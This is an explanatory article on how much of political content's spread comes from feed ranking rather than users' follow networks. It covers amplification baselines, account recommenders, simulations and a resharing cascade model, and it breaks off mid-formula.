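# Telling apart the feed algorithm and the friend network in the spread of political content

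## How a political post reaches a person's news feed

A news feed is the scrolling list of posts that a social platform such as Facebook, Instagram, Threads or X shows to a user who opens the app. Some posts come from people and organisations the user has chosen to hear from, and on most large platforms today, others come from strangers. A set of computer programs, commonly called "the algorithm", selects and orders the posts. Politicians, journalists and researchers have argued for years over how much these programs promote political content. The argument is hard to settle because political content also spreads through users' own choices. People befriend others who share their politics, subscribe to the parties they support and pass on what they agree with.

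### One post, four routes

Take an invented case. A party's Facebook page publishes a short video about rents on a Tuesday morning, and that evening a nurse called Nadia sees it in her feed. Perhaps she subscribes to the page. Perhaps an old school friend reshared the video, which means he passed it on to his own friends. Perhaps someone posted it in a tenants' group that she joined last year. Or Nadia has no link to the page at all, and Facebook inserted the video as a recommendation because its models predicted that she would watch it. (The party could also have paid to put it there. Advertising runs by separate rules, and the figures below leave it out.)

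An in-network post reaches a Facebook user through an account they follow, which can be a friend, a page or a group. An out-of-network post comes from an account the user does not follow, and Facebook adds it to the feed as a recommendation. The follow graph is the record of who is friends with whom and which pages, groups and other accounts each user has chosen to follow.

When a friend reshares the video, it reaches Nadia through a tie she made herself, even if she has never heard of its author. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), a study of Twitter in February 2023, found that even the chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, without personalised ranking, seemed to include authors whom participants did not follow. This was because retweets by followed accounts are recorded under the original author's name. An analyst who sorts posts by author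 would wrongly attribute these retweets to the platform rather than to the accounts that shared them.

The routes also differ in how many people they can reach. González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024), in *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, traced about one billion posts that US adults reshared at least once between July 2020 and February 2021. Facebook capped a user's friends at 5,000 but set no limit on a page's followers. CNN's page had about 40 million. A post from such a page can reach millions of people even if no friends reshare it and Facebook doesn't recommend it to people who don't follow the page. Most of the content in their data that was not misinformation spread mainly this way, from one page to many people, while misinformation relied more on long chains of friends.

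### From inventory to impression

Whichever route is open, the video must pass through several steps before Nadia sees it. Her inventory is all the posts her feed could show at that moment, before ranking. González-Bailón and colleagues explain that on Facebook in 2020, advertisements aside, this inventory came only from her own graph, meaning her friends, the accounts she followed and the groups she had joined. Once a platform recommends strangers' posts, the inventory becomes vastly larger, and scoring all of it for every user would take far too much computation. So the platform first roughly narrows the inventory, a step engineers call candidate selection.

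In 2023, Twitter (renamed X later that year) published code for its "For You" feed and described how the feed selected posts. Each time a user opened the feed, the system picked about 1,500 candidates from hundreds of millions of posts. For posts from followed accounts, a model called Real Graph estimated how likely the user and the author were to engage with each other, and the system included more posts from authors with higher estimates.

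Two methods supplied the out-of-network candidates. The first used recent engagement by the people a user follows and by people with similar interests, and it supplied about 15% of the posts in the timeline. The second supplied more, by comparing numerical profiles of users and posts. It included a map of 145,000 communities, each built around a cluster of influential accounts, and linked each post to the communities where it was popular.

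The next step is ranking, which scores and orders the inventory to decide which posts a user sees. In practice, only the candidates that pass the first cut get a full score. At Twitter, a neural network estimated the probability of ten kinds of engagement for each candidate, such as a like or a reply, and the system ordered the posts by the resulting scores. This stage did not take into account whether a candidate was in-network or out-of-network. Filters then adjusted the list for balance and variety, and a last step mixed in advertisements and suggestions of accounts to follow.

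The process ends in an impression, or view, which is one appearance of a post on a user's screen. Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report*, a quarterly account of what people in the United States see in Facebook's Feed, counts a view when a post covers at least half the screen for at least a quarter of a second. If Nadia flicked past the party's video without taking it in, she probably still produced an impression. Exposure in this sense means only that the post was on her screen, whether or not it influenced her.

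Nadia chose her subscriptions and groups and accepted her friends, and that evening she opened the app and scrolled as far as the video. Facebook decided nearly everything in between: whether strangers' posts could enter the inventory, which candidates to keep, and what kind of predicted behaviour would give a post a high score.

The algorithm therefore affects which in-network posts a person sees, too. Suppose Nadia's friends, pages and groups produced 400 posts that day and she scrolled through 60. The ranking picked those 60, as it would have in 2020, when all 400 came from her own graph. The friend network can also affect recommendations. Under a system like Twitter's of 2023, the party's video might have reached her as an out-of-network post because several of her friends had liked it. The share of out-of-network posts in a feed is therefore a poor measure of the algorithm's share of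 the exposure, although people often use it as one.

### Why a follow graph leans to one side

Homophily is the tendency of people to be connected to others like themselves, in this case people with similar politics. Because of it, a party's video can do well even without special help from the platform, since it disproportionately reaches people who will like it and whose friends will like it too.

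Some ties between similar people exist because people prefer others like themselves, which sociologists call choice homophily. For example, Nadia follows a commentator because she agrees with him, and she mutes a cousin whose posts annoy her. Other ties join similar people because of where they live, work or get introduced, which is called induced homophily. If seven in ten voters in Nadia's town support one party, a resident who made friends there without considering politics would still have about seven in ten friends on that side. Only a higher share would hint at preference, and even that could come from a workplace or church that leans further toward that party than the town does.

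Many ties on older platforms seem to result from circumstance. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which rejected the Federal Trade Commission's claim that Meta holds a monopoly in social networking, describes longtime users' friend lists as often outdated archives of college friends and people from summer camp. Platforms also prompt people to form ties. According to the opinion, TikTok encourages users to import their phone contacts and their Facebook and Instagram friends, then uses those lists to suggest accounts to follow. A follow that began as a suggestion looks the same in the data as any other.

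How a follow tie arose probably matters little in an experiment that swaps the feed ranking for a few weeks. The follow graph is unlikely to change much in that time, and a tie carries posts in the same way whatever its origin. The origin does affect what one may conclude from the results, because some ties exist only because the platform suggested them or because years of ranking kept showing someone an account until they followed it. Any comparison that holds the follow graph fixed counts those ties as the user's own choices.

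### What the main feeds contain in 2026

In 2020 Facebook's Feed did not show people posts from outside their network, so a party's video could reach a large audience only through followers, friends and groups, with the ranking algorithm selecting among their posts. Instagram added out-of-network recommendations to the end of its feed in 2020 and mixed them into the feed a year later, and X and Threads made the same change in 2023, according to a June 2026 post by Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, reprinted on Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm* page. Twitter said that posts in its "For You" feed that year were on average half in-network and half out-of-network.

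Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026) breaks down views in Facebook's US Feed by where the post came from. It excludes advertisements and anything people watch elsewhere in the app.

| Source of the view | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Friends | 19.2% | 20.2% |
| Groups the user joined | 14.3% | 14.6% |
| Pages and other public accounts the user follows | 14.7% | 14.8% |
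| Accounts with no connection to the user | 39.0% | 36.6% |
| Other (events, logging discrepancies) | 12.8% | 13.8% |

A little over a third of Facebook's Feed is out-of-network, and about half is in-network. In 2021, 57% of the posts people saw came from family and friends, according to Meta's *Introducing the Widely Viewed Content Report* (2021). That share has since fallen to about 20%. Meta cautions that its definitions shift and that comparisons over time may be imperfect, but the fall seems too large for changes in definitions to explain. Trial evidence in the antitrust case also showed that original posts from friends made up less than 15% of the posts in Facebook's Feed and 5% of those in Instagram's.

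Meta's own count for Facebook's Feed in the United States does not support two broader statements about feeds. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia wrote that feeds once full of friends' posts now mostly display unconnected content, and Mosseri's post describes the main feed on every major app as "mostly accounts you never decided to follow". In Meta's count, even if every view in the "other" row came from a stranger, the total for April to June would be 50.4%. The court's figure for friends' original posts does not show that most content is unconnected either, because pages and groups, which users also chose, supplied a further 29.4% of views in that quarter. The two statements fit better as descriptions of time spent in the whole app, much of which goes to Reels, the short videos that come almost entirely from strangers, but Meta's count is the better guide to the Feed itself.

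No comparable percentage for 2026 seems to be public for Instagram, Threads or X. The closest statement for Instagram and Threads is Mosseri's "mostly". Meta's *Instagram Threads Feed AI system* page says only that the feed blends posts from followed accounts with recommended ones. In the notes to its May 2026 code release, X describes a similar blend, all ranked by a single model based on Grok, its in-house language model. It is unclear whether X is still near the even split of 2023.

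None of these figures is specific to politics, and platforms have at times treated political posts differently from other posts. During the 2024 US election campaign, Sherwood News reported that Threads by default limited recommendations of political posts from accounts a user did not follow. Meta's *Our Approach to Political Content* describes a policy of treating political content more like any other content. Under this policy, Meta may recommend it to non-followers on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and people who want less of it have a control to reduce it. A finding about how political posts spread on Threads in mid-2024 therefore describes a feed that restricted one of Nadia's four routes by default.

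The out-of-network share also depends on what users do. People post less in public than they used to, and an internal Instagram document from the trial described "running out of" posts from friends and family to show. When friends post less, recommendations take up more of the feed even if the ranking system is unchanged. The pool of recommended content may soon widen again. On Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said that AI-generated, personalised content would join posts from followed accounts and other creators in the feeds. Meta also reported on the call that more than half of the recommended posts in Instagram's Feed were less than a day old, double the share of a year earlier, so recommendations can increasingly carry the day's political news.

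### The question to measure

A platform can change the mix of recommended posts and posts from followed accounts in people's feeds without anyone changing whom they follow. Pixel Envy's *Adam Mosseri Says Threads Will Now Show You More of the Stuff* quotes a November 2024 post in which Mosseri announced that Threads would, from that day, show fewer recommendations and more posts from followed accounts. He told creators to expect their reach to fall among non-followers and rise among followers.

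The question is this: of the exposure to a given kind of political content, how much would remain if the ranking were different and the follow graph the same? Write V(r, g) for the number of impressions that a set of posts receives under ranking r and follow graph g, and r′ for the alternative ranking. The share that would remain is

V(r′, g) / V(r, g).

Suppose the party's posts received one million impressions last month and would have received 700,000 under r′. The ratio is then 0.7, and the actual ranking added the other 30% of impressions relative to r′. The ratio can also exceed one, which would mean that the actual ranking reduced the posts' impressions. The result depends on the choice of r′, including whether it allows recommendations at all, so a figure for "the algorithm's share" is hard to interpret unless its author names the alternative ranking.

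The numerator and denominator use the same g, so homophily is present in both. The fraction therefore does not attribute to the algorithm any exposure that like-minded friends would have supplied under either ranking. However, the friends' behaviour can change with the ranking. Nadia's school friend could reshare the video only because he had seen it, most likely in his own feed, and under r′ he might never have come across it. The numerator has to include such knock-on losses and gains, which is a large part of what makes it hard to measure. Nobody can observe the answer for Nadia's single impression, because she had only one feed that evening. The question can be answered only across many posts and many users.

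The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their recommender systems pose to elections, and a regulator reading an assessment has to know whether the recommender system or users' own networks produced the pattern it describes. Courts would face the same question under proposals like the bill that US Representatives Anna Eshoo and Tom Malinowski reintroduced in 2021, which would make companies liable when their algorithms amplify misinformation that leads to offline violence. Platforms need to answer it before they change a ranking in the hope of changing what people see. Researchers who study political division need to answer it too, because a new ranking can do little about posts that Nadia's friends would have sent her anyway.

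## Deciding what the feed should be compared with

Anyone who claims that an algorithm boosts a party's posts is comparing the feed people have with some other feed, even if they never name it. Researchers usually express the comparison as an amplification ratio:

amplification = (share of users reached under the ranking in use ÷ share of users reached under the baseline) − 1

The baseline is the feed that the ranked feed is compared with. Suppose that on one day 3% of users with the ranked feed see at least one of a party's posts, against 2% of users with the baseline feed. The amplification is 3 ÷ 2 − 1, or +50%. A figure of 0% means equal reach, +100% means double the reach, and a negative figure means that the ranking reduced the party's reach. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021) defined amplification this way to compare Twitter's ranked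 feed with the chronological feed of a holdback group, a random set of users whom Twitter had left without personalised ranking.

Reach counts each person once, however many of the posts they see, so it can move in the opposite direction from impressions. Suppose that the users in the example whom the party reaches see one of its posts each on the ranked feed and three each on the baseline feed. Out of every 100 users, the ranked feed then reaches three and produces three impressions, while the baseline feed reaches two and produces six. Amplification is +50% in reach and −50% in impressions.

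A party's amplification can also differ from that of its individual politicians because, as Huszár and colleagues point out, politicians may reach overlapping audiences. For example, two candidates might each reach 2% of users under the baseline and 3% under the ranking. If they reach the same people under the baseline but have no audience in common under the ranking, the party's reach rises from 2% to 6%. The party's amplification is then +200%, although each candidate's is +50%.

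The ratio also differs from the share of exposure that the ranking supplied. In the earlier example, the ranking supplied 30% of the party's impressions, so the amplification in impressions is 1 ÷ 0.7 − 1, or about +43%.

### One feed against five baselines

The same arithmetic works for a single feed, with shares of posts in place of shares of users. Suppose 72% of the political posts in Nadia's feed come from her own side. The table uses invented figures to compare her feed with five alternatives.

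| Baseline | Own-side share in the baseline | Amplification of own-side posts |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of political posts from the whole platform | 40% | +80% |
| Most popular political posts on the platform | 45% | +60% |
| Chronological feed of the accounts she follows | 68% | +6% |
| Full inventory from the accounts she follows | 70% | +3% |
| Previous version of the ranking | 75% | −4% |

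Her feed is the same in every row. It differs from the platform-wide sample by 32 percentage points, but 30 of those are already present in her inventory before any ranking, because of the people she befriended and the pages she subscribed to. Someone who attributes the +80% to the algorithm has mostly measured her friends' politics. The platform-wide sample is still a sensible baseline for measuring how far her view of politics departs from what the platform's users post.

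Ordering posts by overall popularity ignores the follow graph too, since everyone sees the same list. The bill that Eshoo and Malinowski reintroduced in 2021 exempted chronological feeds, feeds ordered by overall popularity and content that users deliberately look for. Kristian Lum and Tomo Lazovich's *The Myth of "The Algorithm"* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats these exemptions as a guide to what the drafters might have considered neutral. Popularity seems a poor neutral baseline, because the number of likes a post gets depends partly on how the feed ranked it.

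Comparing Nadia's feed with her inventory isolates how the feed selects from the posts available to her. Nobody could read a whole inventory, so this baseline amounts to a random draw from it, unlike any existing feed. The researcher also has to decide which posts the inventory includes. Where a platform recommends strangers' posts, the inventory is close to the whole platform, and the 70% in the table holds only for posts from accounts she follows.

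People can use a chronological feed and experimenters can assign one, which probably explains much of its popularity as a baseline. On today's platforms, however, switching to it both removes recommended posts and reorders the rest. To separate the two effects, a researcher needs an intermediate feed that still ranks posts from followed accounts but contains no recommendations.

The previous ranking is the natural baseline for engineers deciding whether to launch a change, but it hides slow drift. Ten successive changes that each add 2% compound to about 22%, though no single test would show more than 2%.

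Even with the baseline settled, the same result can look larger or smaller depending on which side's posts a researcher reports. If the rest of the political posts in Nadia's feed come from the other side, that side makes up 28% of her feed and 30% of her inventory. The difference of two percentage points is a relative gain of 3% for her own side and a relative loss of 7% for the other.

### Why a chronological feed is not neutral

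A chronological feed favours accounts that post often. Suppose Nadia follows a campaign account that posts 20 times a day and a councillor who posts once. If she reads only the newest posts in her chronological feed, she may miss the councillor's. Compared with that feed, a ranking that limits repeats from the same author would appear to suppress the campaign account, although one could equally say that it removes an advantage the campaign gained by posting so much.

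The follow graph is a harder problem because it has already been shaped by the platform's past rankings and account suggestions and, as Lum and Lazovich point out, its search results. An account that gained followers because the platform made it more visible keeps those followers in the chronological feed. The comparison then treats them as part of the account's natural audience and subtracts their contribution when measuring the algorithm's effect.

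Lum and Lazovich illustrated this with a small simulation of 100 accounts. In each round, every account posts a random number from the same bell curve, which stands for its interests at that moment. The most relevant posts for a user are those whose numbers lie closest to the user's own. The simulated ranking gives each post the score

distance between the two numbers − b × (1 if the author is in the favoured group, 0 if not)

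and shows each user the posts with the lowest scores. If b is zero, only relevance counts. If b is larger, posts from an arbitrary group of accounts rise in everyone's feed for no good reason. Each user then follows each account shown with a probability of 0.05.

After 50 rounds, Lum and Lazovich measured amplification over five more. They divided the favoured accounts' appearances in ranked timelines by their appearances in chronological ones, so a ratio of 1 means no amplification. When the bias had been the same throughout, the ratio was about 1 at every level of bias, because the favoured accounts had gained extra followers during the 50 biased rounds and the chronological feed delivered their posts to all of them. If the first 50 rounds had been unbiased, a large bias in the last five would have produced a ratio of about 4.

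In another run, b was 1 for the first 50 rounds and changed only afterwards. When the later bias was small, the measured result fell below 1, so accounts that still received an unearned boost would have looked suppressed.

The simulated users follow accounts at random, and on average they all have the same interests. Lum and Lazovich chose this simple setting because it was the only one in which they could easily define an uncontroversial neutral baseline. The simulation shows that a biased history can completely hide a large advantage, but because the setting is so simple, the fourfold figure is not an estimate for any real platform.

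The measured result of 1 is also the right answer to a narrower question, which is whether the favoured accounts would lose impressions if the simulated platform switched to a chronological feed tomorrow. They would not, because their followers would still receive their posts. The figure is misleading only if the question is whether the platform has helped those accounts over its whole history.

Lum and Lazovich suggest avoiding baselines where possible. For overtly harmful content, they would count how many people see it. For fairness between groups, they would measure how unequal the groups' exposure is and how satisfied readers are. Both approaches are useful, but neither can separate the effect of the ranking from that of the friend network, since a party can get more exposure than its rivals through the ranking or the network.

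### What account recommendations do to the graph

Platforms also shape the follow graph directly, through account recommenders such as Facebook's "People You May Know" and Twitter's "Who to Follow". *WTF* (Gupta, Goel and colleagues, 2013), written by Twitter engineers, credits "Who to Follow" with creating millions of connections a day. *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) cites a claim that algorithmic recommendations account for more than half of links. If these suggestions make people's networks more one-sided, a chronological feed used as a baseline already contains some of the platform's influence.

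The launch of Twitter's recommender on July 30, 2010 gave researchers an unusually clean before-and-after comparison. *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure* (Su, Sharma and Goel, 2016) found that new follow ties rose about 22%, from 7.7 million a day in the four weeks before the launch to 9.5 million a day in the four weeks after the rollout. Accounts with at least 100,000 followers gained new followers about 50% faster than before, compared with about 15% faster for accounts with fewer than 10,000.

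Much of this gap arises because the recommender draws its candidates from the accounts that a user's contacts follow, so it suggests an account roughly in proportion to its follower count. All else equal, that adds the same percentage to every account's follower count each day, say 0.05%. The largest accounts had been growing by about 0.1% a day, so this raises their growth rate by half. Accounts with a few hundred followers had been growing by about 0.3% a day, so it raises theirs by a sixth. In data from 2015, Su and colleagues also found that users accepted suggestions of the most popular accounts more than three times as often as the average suggestion.

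In politics, this probably helped party leaders and famous commentators more than local candidates, but Su and colleagues did not measure political leaning. Their closest measure was the share of new ties that closed a triangle, joining a user to someone already connected to one of the user's contacts, which rose from 72% to 75%. If Nadia's contacts lean one way, their contacts probably do too, but we would need data on users' politics to know whether the extra ties made her network more one-sided than her own choices would have.

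In *Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization in online social networks*, Santos, Lelkes and Levin (2021) simulated a recommender that suggests people who share many contacts with the user and ignores opinions. Clusters of like-minded users, which they call "inadvertent echo chambers", formed even though no one was trying to avoid disagreement.

*Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization* (Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues, 2026) places that recommender at one end of a scale and one based only on similar opinions at the other. In each round, every simulated user accepts one suggested contact and drops an existing one at random. All users then adjust their opinions under the influence of their contacts. The whole population ends up on the same side when suggestions are random, but splits into opposing camps when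 the preference for shared contacts or similar opinions is strong enough. A weaker preference is enough to cause the split when the recommender relies on opinions, and giving shared contacts a little weight can then keep the network connected.

Because these simulated users accept every suggestion and make no ties of their own, the model cannot show how much of a real network's homophily comes from recommendations. *How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks* (2026) uses a more demanding baseline, comparing friend-of-a-friend suggestions with free choice among everyone who shares a user's opinion. The suggestions still led to more polarisation and broke the network into many disconnected pieces.

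Zhang and colleagues got the opposite result for homophily. In their model, new users keep arriving, meet strangers, then meet their new friends' friends, and a recommender adds further ties. Suggesting friends of friends lowered homophily, while suggesting people with similar characteristics raised it. Differences in model design seem to explain why this result disagrees with the other models. Zhang and colleagues' recommender picks any friend of a friend with equal probability, while Santos and colleagues' favours people who share many contacts with the user, which keeps suggestions inside tight groups. Opinions also change in one model, whereas group membership is fixed in the other. The direction of the effect therefore can't be predicted just from knowing that a platform suggests friends of friends.

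The most direct political evidence from a real platform comes from Twitter in the autumn of 2022. In *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms*, Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2024) set up 20 automated accounts, each starting by following one candidate in a close US Senate race. Half then followed people suggested by Twitter's "Who to Follow" feature, and the other half followed people their existing contacts had retweeted. The researchers also sampled 928 real followers of the same candidates for comparison.

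| How the network grew | Right-leaning contacts, Republican start | Left-leaning contacts, Democratic start |
|---|---|---|
| Following "Who to Follow" suggestions | 19.6% | 40.5% |
| Following people whom contacts retweeted | 78.9% | 51.2% |
| Real followers of the candidates | 42.5% | 46.7% |

Many of the contacts outside the 19.6% were neutral rather than left-leaning. The recommender still produced the least one-sided networks for both parties, even though the accounts it suggested were more densely connected to one another than those in the retweet-based networks. A tight-knit network can evidently be politically mixed, so closed triangles are weaker evidence of homophily.

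The audit used only 20 accounts, one of which was suspended partway through. The automated accounts accepted every suggestion and never liked or posted anything. Real users reject some suggestions, which may make their networks more one-sided. Duskin and colleagues think that the interaction between the recommender and users' choices matters, and the real followers they studied did fall between the two automated groups. The results give some reason to doubt that account suggestions were the main source of political lean in a chronological baseline on Twitter in 2022.

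A randomised test would be stronger. *An Experimental Study of Structural Diversity in Social Networks* (2019) describes one that varied the accounts Twitter suggested to newcomers. Among people who followed all 20 suggestions, this changed how similar the accounts in their new networks were to one another. People who accept every suggestion are unusual, but the experiment shows that a platform can randomise its account recommender separately from its feed. Adding a measure of political leaning would address the open question directly.

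### A network that segregates without ranking

Users might sort themselves by party even if no algorithm favoured anything. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) simulated a platform with 500 users, each played by a large language model with a persona from a US election survey. Over 10,000 steps, users could post about a news item, repost someone else's post or follow another user. The network became strongly segregated. Its average E–I index (ties between groups minus ties within groups, divided by all ties) was −0.84, which means that about 92% of ties joined users of the same political group.

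Larooij and Törnberg describe this basic version as free of recommendation algorithms, but half of each ten-post timeline consisted of popular posts from accounts the user did not follow, which is a simple form of ranking. Their chronological variant, which showed strangers' posts newest first, is better evidence, and homophily did not fall in it. The ranking did affect who became famous. Without it, the most-followed user had 56 followers on average, down from 203, and the link between extreme partisanship and a large following grew stronger. When Larooij and Törnberg showed users more posts from the other side, the network hardly changed.

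Given this result, a segregated follow graph alone is weaker evidence that ranking caused the segregation. The result cannot show how much of the homophily on Facebook or X comes from users' own preferences. A language model playing a partisan may choose contacts in a more partisan way than a person would. The simulated users also have no school friends, cousins or colleagues, and such ties could make a real network more or less mixed than one built on politics and news.

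Larooij and Törnberg acknowledge that simulations of this kind are hard to validate. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) offers some reassurance. It used 13,835 simulated users to test ways of increasing engagement with verified news, and adding news posts to their feeds had effects largely in the same direction as in a comparable study with people. But that comparison was about engagement with news, and a simulation that predicts people's likes correctly could still be wrong about whom they follow.

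### Short-run and long-run effects

The algorithm's effect on exposure depends on whether the follow graph has time to change. A new ranking at first distributes posts over the existing graph, but over time people also follow different accounts because of what they see in the feed. An experiment on X found that the algorithmic feed changed whom users followed.

Using V(r, g) again for impressions under ranking r and follow graph g, write g(r) for the graph that grows under r. The long-run comparison between the ranking in use and an alternative r′ then splits into two factors:

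V(r, g(r)) / V(r′, g(r′)) = [V(r, g(r)) / V(r′, g(r))] × [V(r′, g(r)) / V(r′, g(r′))]

The factor that uses the same graph in its numerator and denominator is the short-run effect. The other factor keeps the ranking the same and gives the effect of the graph's history. Lum and Lazovich's simulation uses a large, constant bias and compares it with an unbiased past. In that case, the short-run factor is about 1 and the history factor is about 4.

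*Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (2023) reports a short-run result. Among 51 far-left participants, the ranking amplified posts from far-left accounts they already followed by 21.8% (95% confidence interval 5.0% to 42.6%). The figure measures how Twitter treated existing ties, regardless of how those ties formed.

Long-run effects are much harder to measure. *Segregation Before Polarization* (2026), another modelling study, found that recommending content can divide a network into separate groups before their opinions diverge, so a researcher who tracked only opinions would miss the division at first.

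Comparing a network before and after a change can mislead as well, because networks change on their own. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare against the network that would have grown without recommendations. In their simulations, a before-and-after comparison roughly doubled the apparent effect of friend-of-a-friend suggestions on clustering, the tendency of a user's contacts to know one another. For suggestions based on similarity, it showed an effect in the wrong direction.

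Randomising users does not fully solve the problem, because users in the two groups connect to one another. Zhang and colleagues found that simulated experiments, even when adjusted for these connections, overstated the effect of similarity-based suggestions on homophily and understated the effect of friend-of-a-friend suggestions.

Switching a recommender off does not quickly restore the old network either. Suppose Nadia follows a commentator the recommender suggested, and a colleague then discovers and follows the same commentator through her. The colleague's tie would not exist without the suggestion, even though it looks like a free choice. In Zhang and colleagues' model, such indirect ties continued to make up the same share of new ties after the recommendations stopped.

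On a real platform, the alternative history may not be clearly defined. Su and colleagues point out that without Twitter's recommender, people might have turned to lists of suggested accounts on other websites, which could have favoured famous accounts even more. A long-run estimate therefore depends on what we assume people would have done instead.

No fixed number of weeks separates the short run from the long run. Researchers can check which one a study is closer to measuring by recording whom participants follow at the start and end. If the two groups' follow lists have barely diverged, the result is close to a short-run effect. A holdback group that lasts for years, as Twitter's did, gives something closer to a long-run comparison, although other users' ranked feeds have still helped shape the network its members belong to.

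### How to state a claim about amplification

A usable claim includes the component, the baseline, the population and the time span. "The algorithm boosts Party A by 50%" lacks all four. A complete version, with invented details, would be: "In April 2026, the ranking of Facebook's main feed showed Party A's posts to 50% more adults in the Netherlands on an average day than a chronological feed of the accounts they already followed would have."

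The component being studied could be the feed ranking, the recommendation of strangers' posts, the account recommender, search or content moderation. A finding about one is weak evidence about the others. The population includes both the users and the posts, since a ranking may treat a party's elected politicians differently from its supporters' pages. The time span matters because platforms often change their rankings, and follow graphs change with them. Anyone making a claim about the long run also has to say how the follow graph would have grown under the alternative.

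## What homophily does to reshares, comments and likes

Suppose Nadia likes the party's video about rents. The like count goes up by one, but only people who already have the video on their screens see that count. If she reshares the video instead, it can appear in her friends' feeds, and any of them can pass it on to their friends. Nadia's friends and their friends lean toward her side, so homophily affects who sees the video at every reshare. It affects a like mostly once, through the audience the video already had.

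Likes and comments can bring a post new viewers only if the platform uses them to decide what to show people. A ranking that rewards engagement may show a much-liked video to more people, as Facebook's did from 2018, with extra weight on comments and reshares. A platform can also show people a post because a friend engaged with it, as Twitter did in 2023. In a chronological feed without such features, Nadia's like would bring the video no new viewers, but her reshare would still go to her friends.

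Comments can also help a post by holding people's attention. In an experiment in *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), respondents saw three posts with supportive comments, opposing comments or none. Either kind of comment increased viewing time by about 25 to 27 seconds, or roughly 40%. If longer viewing time raises a post's ranking, even opposing comments could help it spread.

### A two-group model of resharing

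A small model with invented figures shows how much the repetition matters. The population has two political sides of equal size, and someone on the party's side publishes a post. Thirty contacts see the post, and thirty contacts see each reshare. Viewers on the party's side reshare it with probability 0.04, and viewers on the other side with probability 0.005. A fraction h of each person's contacts are on that person's side, so h = 0.5 means no homophily.

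The average viewer of the original post reshares it with probability 0.04h + 0.005(1 − h). This is 0.0225 when half of contacts are on the same side and 0.033 when 80% are, a rise of 47%. If people liked posts at these rates, the same increase in homophily would raise likes by only 47% on a post that nobody could reshare.

For reshares, this is only the first step. The matrix gives the average number of new sharers that each sharer produces.

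| | New sharers on the post's side | New sharers on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Sharer on the post's side | 30 × h × 0.04 = 1.2h | 30 × (1 − h) × 0.005 = 0.15(1 − h) |
| Sharer on the other side | 30 × (1 − h) × 0.04 = 1.2(1 − h) | 30 × h × 0.005 = 0.15h |

Write A for the expected number of sharers, counting the author, in a cascade that starts on the post's side, and B for one that starts on the other side. Every new sharer starts a smaller cascade of the same kind, so

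A = 1 + 1.2h × A + 0.15(1 − h) × B

B = 1 + 1.2(1 − h) × A + 0.15h × B

and solving the two equations gives

A = (1.15 − 0.3h) / (0.82 − 0.99h).

| Same-side contacts | Reshares per viewer of the original post | Expected sharers | Expected views | Of which on the other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0225 | 3.1 | 92 | 46 |
| 60% | 0.0260 | 4.3 | 129 | 53 |
| 70% | 0.0295 | 7.4 | 222 | 71 |
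| 80% | 0.0330 | 32.5 | 975 | 214 |
| 90% | 0.0365 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

When same-side contacts rise from 50% to 80%, the expected number of sharers rises from about 3 to about 32, even though the first step grows by only 47%. The denominator reaches zero at about 83%. Above that, each generation of sharers is on average larger than the last, and the cascade grows without limit.

This growth also increases likes and comments when people can reshare the post, because each reshare shows it to new people. If people like the post at the same rates as they reshare it, the expected number of likes rises from about 2 to about 32. A high like count on a widely reshared post may therefore reflect the reshares more than the post's appeal to any one viewer.

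This effect depends on the gap between the two reshare rates. If both sides reshared with probability 0.0225, the expected number of sharers would be about 3 at every level of homophily. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of models of how opinions and information spread, similarly reports that homophily makes little difference in simulations where a single exposure is enough to pass information on, but greatly increases reach where people need several. Either a partisan gap in reshare rates or a need for repeated exposure can therefore allow homophily to increase reach substantially. In a homophilous network, a partisan video can spread further than a weather warning with the same average appeal, even if the ranking treats the two identically.

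### How the ranking multiplies the effect

The model's figure of thirty viewers per share already reflects the ranking's effect, since the ranking decides how many friends see a reshare. Suppose a new ranking cuts the figure to 27. Without homophily, the expected number of sharers falls from 3.1 to 2.5, and total views fall by 25%. With 80% same-side contacts, the expected number of sharers falls from 32.5 to 8.0, and total views fall by 78%.

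In the notation used earlier, the same change in ranking gives a V(r′, g) / V(r, g) of about 0.75 for the mixed network and 0.22 for the homophilous one. The effects of the algorithm and the friend network multiply, so a post's reach cannot be divided into a part due to each. A large drop in a party's reach after a ranking change also does not show that the old ranking favoured that party. Here the ranking treated both sides alike, and the drop was large because the cascade had been close to the point of unlimited growth.

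The fraction h can also depend on the ranking, because it describes only the people who see a reshare, and they may be more one-sided than the sharer's whole friend list. *Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement* (Shaw, 2025) distinguishes the homophily users create by choosing their connections from the homophily a platform adds by choosing whose activity to show them. Facebook could show Nadia's reshares to her closest political allies first, and so raise h for her without changing her friend list.

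The model's simplifications mostly exaggerate the size of large cascades. In the model, every viewer is new, but like-minded friends often know one another and would see the same post several times. A cascade that "grows without limit" would in practice stop when it ran out of people. Outcomes are also more uneven than the averages suggest. With 80% same-side contacts, about 36% of posts get no reshares, and a few large cascades pull the average up to 32. Even at 90%, about 85% of cascades die out. A single viral post is therefore poor evidence, because its spread depends so much on luck in the first few steps.

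### How a like-minded audience changes the decision to share

The reshare probabilities in the model stay fixed however friendly the audience is. Real people may share more freely when they expect agreement. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Siderius (2024), in *A Model of Online Misinformation*, analyse this possibility as a game. A user who receives an article can share it, ignore it or publicly dislike it, which on Facebook could mean writing a disparaging comment. The payoff from sharing is

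(u if the article is truthful, −c if it contains misinformation) + κ × reshares − d × dislikes,

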